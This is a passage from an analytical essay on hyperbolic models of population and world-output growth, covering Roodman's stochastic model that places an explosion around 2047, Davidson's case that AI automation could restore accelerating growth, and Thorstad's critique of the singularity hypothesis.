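dy/dt = s·y¹⁺ᴮ.

We can solve dy/dt = s·y¹⁺ᴮ by following z = y⁻ᴮ, which shrinks as y grows. The rate of change of z is −B·y⁻ᴮ⁻¹ × s·y¹⁺ᴮ, and the powers of y cancel to leave −sB. If y starts at y₀, z therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero after y₀⁻ᴮ/(sB) years, when y becomes infinite.

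For example, take B = 1, roughly von Foerster's value, and a population initially growing at 0.1% a year. It takes 500 years to double, and its growth rate is then 0.2%. The next doubling takes 250 years, the one after that 125, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1,000 years.

No real quantity can complete such a series, so the question is where it stops and what happens before then. Whether a model reaches infinity at all also depends on the exact form of its equation. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reviews the earlier models and describes one by the demographer Ronald Lee in which people and technology feed each other as above, but growth speeds up forever without reaching infinity at any date. The economist Robin Hanson instead described two million years of output as a sum of several exponentials, each growing at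 its own steady rate, with faster ones overtaking slower ones in turn. On that view, the agricultural and industrial revolutions happened when a faster process became large enough to notice, and Hanson suggested that the next such process would double output in a matter of days.

### Ten thousand simulated histories

Roodman's own model adds random shocks to account for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In each short step of time, the economy grows by s·yᴮ plus a constant plus a random shock. Finance researchers use similar equations for share prices. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits the model to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

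The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last.

Roodman used the fitted model to plot twenty alternative histories starting from 10,000 BCE. In one, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. When the model starts from 2019 instead, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output only a possibility, but says it hardly helped.

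That last probability can't be taken at face value, because it assumes that the equation is right. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to one date, simulating forward to the next, and checking where the true figure fell among the simulations. If the equation were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, and three in a row that high should occur in at most about 1% of such tests. The four results since 1990 were all low, so growth has been slower than the equation predicted from the earlier data.

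GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, the next takes 13 years, the one after that takes 9, and output reaches infinity around 2060. Roodman also draws a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047. It passes through $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. A curve through both points requires growth of about 6.4% in 2019, but actual growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019.

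Since publication, world output has fallen below the same curve, which reaches about $130 trillion in 2026. Growth of 3% a year from 2019 gives about $90 trillion. Even an explosion in 2063, the late end of Roodman's range, would require growth of about 5% a year by now if the path were smooth. The model allows for periods of slow growth, so seven years can't refute it. Population's growth rate also fell below its curve before its level fell far below.

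Roodman, who does not present 2047 as a forecast to plan around, concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, so output might surge or collapse, and that the steadiness of the past two centuries may be a poor guide to the future. Roodman also points out that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Economic models usually produce it only because the modeller assumes that technology or population grows at a steady rate. Population growth is a natural candidate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per head kept rising at much the same pace.

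### Steady growth since 1870, and how AI might end it

In the countries with the most advanced technology, which economists call the frontier, output per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up. Total output, however, has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years. Davidson tries to explain both records. On his account, the acceleration came from a loop in which more output led to more people, who produced more output in turn, and the loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children.

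An example shows why losing one link matters so much. Suppose that doubling both workers and capital (machines and buildings) doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. Suppose also that ideas are getting harder to find, so doubling research raises output by only 26%. Then output doubles once, by luck, and people reinvest the gains.

If workers, capital and research all double in response, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5. That is more than another doubling, so growth speeds up. If the number of workers doesn't respond, output rises by a factor of 1.26 × 1.26, or about 1.6. Each round of reinvestment then adds less than the one before, and growth fades unless something else keeps rising. In the twentieth century, this was the number of researchers. Davidson adds that there will be fewer new researchers as population growth slows, so stagnation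 is also highly plausible.

If machines can do what workers and researchers do, AI could restore the missing link between output and labour. Companies could turn extra output into extra labour by building more machines, and the factor would go back to 2.5. Growth could accelerate even if AI doesn't replace everyone. In the example, capital starts with a third of the combined weight of capital and labour, and growth begins to accelerate once automation raises that share above two-thirds.

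Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. The hardest objection to dismiss is that a few tasks AI cannot do might hold back the rest of the economy. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, even if AI could replace human labour broadly.

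Davidson used history to check a forecast rather than to make one. The forecast, by a colleague, Cotra, gave AI capable of making GWP grow by 20% to 30% a year a probability of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson asked whether economic history was a reason to reject it and concluded that it was not. But if the old feedback loop depended on births and the new one would depend on machines, we can't learn from the past 10,000 years when the machines will be good enough. The year 2047 comes from extending a process that, by Davidson's own explanation, stopped in the nineteenth century, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second, independent estimate of when AI will transform the economy.

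### Which record should a forecaster extend?

The forecast depends mostly on the choice of series and starting date.

| Record | Who extended or described it | What it implies if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | Yakovenko | Infinite in 3130 |
| World population, AD 0 to 1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | Infinite in 2026 |
| World population, 1700 to 2000 | Yakovenko | Infinite in 2030 |
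| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Roodman | Infinite around 2047 |
| Frontier output per head since 1870 | Davidson | Just over four times today's level by 2100 |

The last two rows differ partly because one is a total and the other an average. Total output is population multiplied by output per head. If output per head grew by 2% a year everywhere and population followed the UN projection, total output in 2100 would be about five times today's. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of early GWP are little more than estimates of population multiplied by a nearly constant income. The hyperbolic growth in output therefore largely reflects hyperbolic growth in population. Extrapolating from 10,000 years of total output relies on the population trend that broke in the 1960s, while extrapolating from output per head since 1870 leaves out the whole period in which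 growth accelerated.

Davidson would give more weight to the recent record for near forecasts, because its data are better, and more to the long record for distant ones, because it covers more time. The first choice is sensible, but the second is less convincing, since a long record helps only if the same process is still running. The 150 years of steady growth are not strong evidence about the distant future either. Under the formula t/(t + s), a 150-year run has a 67% chance of lasting the 74 years to 2100, which leaves a one-in-three chance that growth speeds up or slows down by then.

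Much of the early data is guesswork. Roodman quotes the compilers of a widely used set of historical population figures, who say they haven't pulled numbers out of the sky and then add, "Well, not often." Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2020 that the ancient figures are too unreliable to favor a smooth hyperbola over a few separate jumps in growth.

Growth certainly accelerated, even if the early population estimates are off by a factor of two. Yakovenko's figures show population growing by about 0.036% a year from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. If the starting figure were wrong by that much, the true rate would be between about 0.026% and 0.046%, still far below the 0.3% of 1400. But we can't see the path growth took between those dates. If there were two jumps, one with farming and one with industry, and such jumps come at random at a constant rate, two in 12,000 years implies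 a chance of about 1% of another by 2100. The hyperbola makes another acceleration almost certain. The truth may well lie between them, since the gaps between revolutions seem to have shortened, but there are few revolutions to compare and historians named them afterwards.

A different kind of hindsight biases the record of frontier growth. Economists usually represent the frontier by the United States, the country that ended up in the lead, but in Baumol's figures Australia was ahead in 1870. A country that starts 20% behind the frontier and catches up over 109 years grows about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than the frontier, so the American record slightly overstates how fast the frontier moved. It probably also overstates how steady frontier growth was. Davidson notes that the steady 2% is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

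Surveys of experts can be affected by the same choice of period. In the survey of growth forecasts that Davidson found most useful, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, and had not asked about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

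World totals avoid the error that De Long found in Baumol's sample, because countries that fall behind stay in the sum. But they also smooth out regional collapses. If the world consisted of ten equal regions, and each lost 30% of its output once in a thousand years, at different times, the total would never fall by more than 3%. Roodman's first two data points are also 5,000 years apart, so a disaster and recovery between them would not show up. This smoothing doesn't bias the average growth rate, since the losses still lower later totals, but it makes the past look safer than it was for any one society. The smoothed record may also be a poor guide to the risk of a setback today, because trade, finance and travel now connect regions, and a shock is more likely to hit all of them at once.

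Comparing separate regions can also test the theory better than any single curve can. The economist Michael Kremer made such a comparison in 1993. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the connected lands of Africa, Asia and Europe. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This comparison includes a population that failed, and it doesn't require an estimate of output in 5000 BCE. There are only five regions, and they differed in much besides size, so the comparison supports the idea that population drove early progress but doesn't determine the value of B.

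### Are hyperbolic assumptions too strong?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes the use of such growth to argue that self-improving AI systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that claims this unusual need very strong evidence, and that fast growth now is not enough, because growth would have to stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. World population is a cautionary example, since its growth looked hyperbolic in 1960 but the authorities now expect it to level off.

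Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's Law going rose 18-fold.

The population example is a good warning against extrapolating curves, but it is a single trend already known to have broken, and the cause doesn't obviously carry over to AI. Population growth slowed because families had fewer children as they grew richer, whereas a company that grows richer from AI has a strong incentive to build more of it. Machines will run into other limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity, and forecasters have to examine those directly.

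Roodman replies that falling research productivity is compatible with accelerating growth as long as all the inputs together, ideas included, bring more than proportional returns. In the reinvestment example, doubling research raised output by only 26%, yet growth still took off when labour could expand. The same could happen with chips. The 18-fold increase in chip research is about four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research. If better chips could do a matching share of the research on the next chips, progress would speed up even though each improvement was harder to find than the last.

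Most of the disagreement is about that "if". Designing a chip takes factories, experiments and time as well as thought, and many forecasters think Moore's Law has ended or soon will, as Thorstad notes. Drugs need clinical trials, which can't finish before patients' bodies respond. The loop might close in software but not in medicine, and explosive growth of GWP requires it to close across most of the economy.

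The two sides also disagree about what counts as extraordinary. Thorstad's demand for very strong evidence seems reasonable if 30% growth is compared with the past 150 years at the frontier, where it is unheard of. Davidson thinks it would be strange to rule out a further rise in the growth rate, and such a rise is less surprising given that the rate rose a hundredfold over 10,000 years. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would do more to settle this, while better estimates of ancient GWP would do little. METR's estimate for Anthropic is an early attempt at such a measurement, but it covers only one company in one month.
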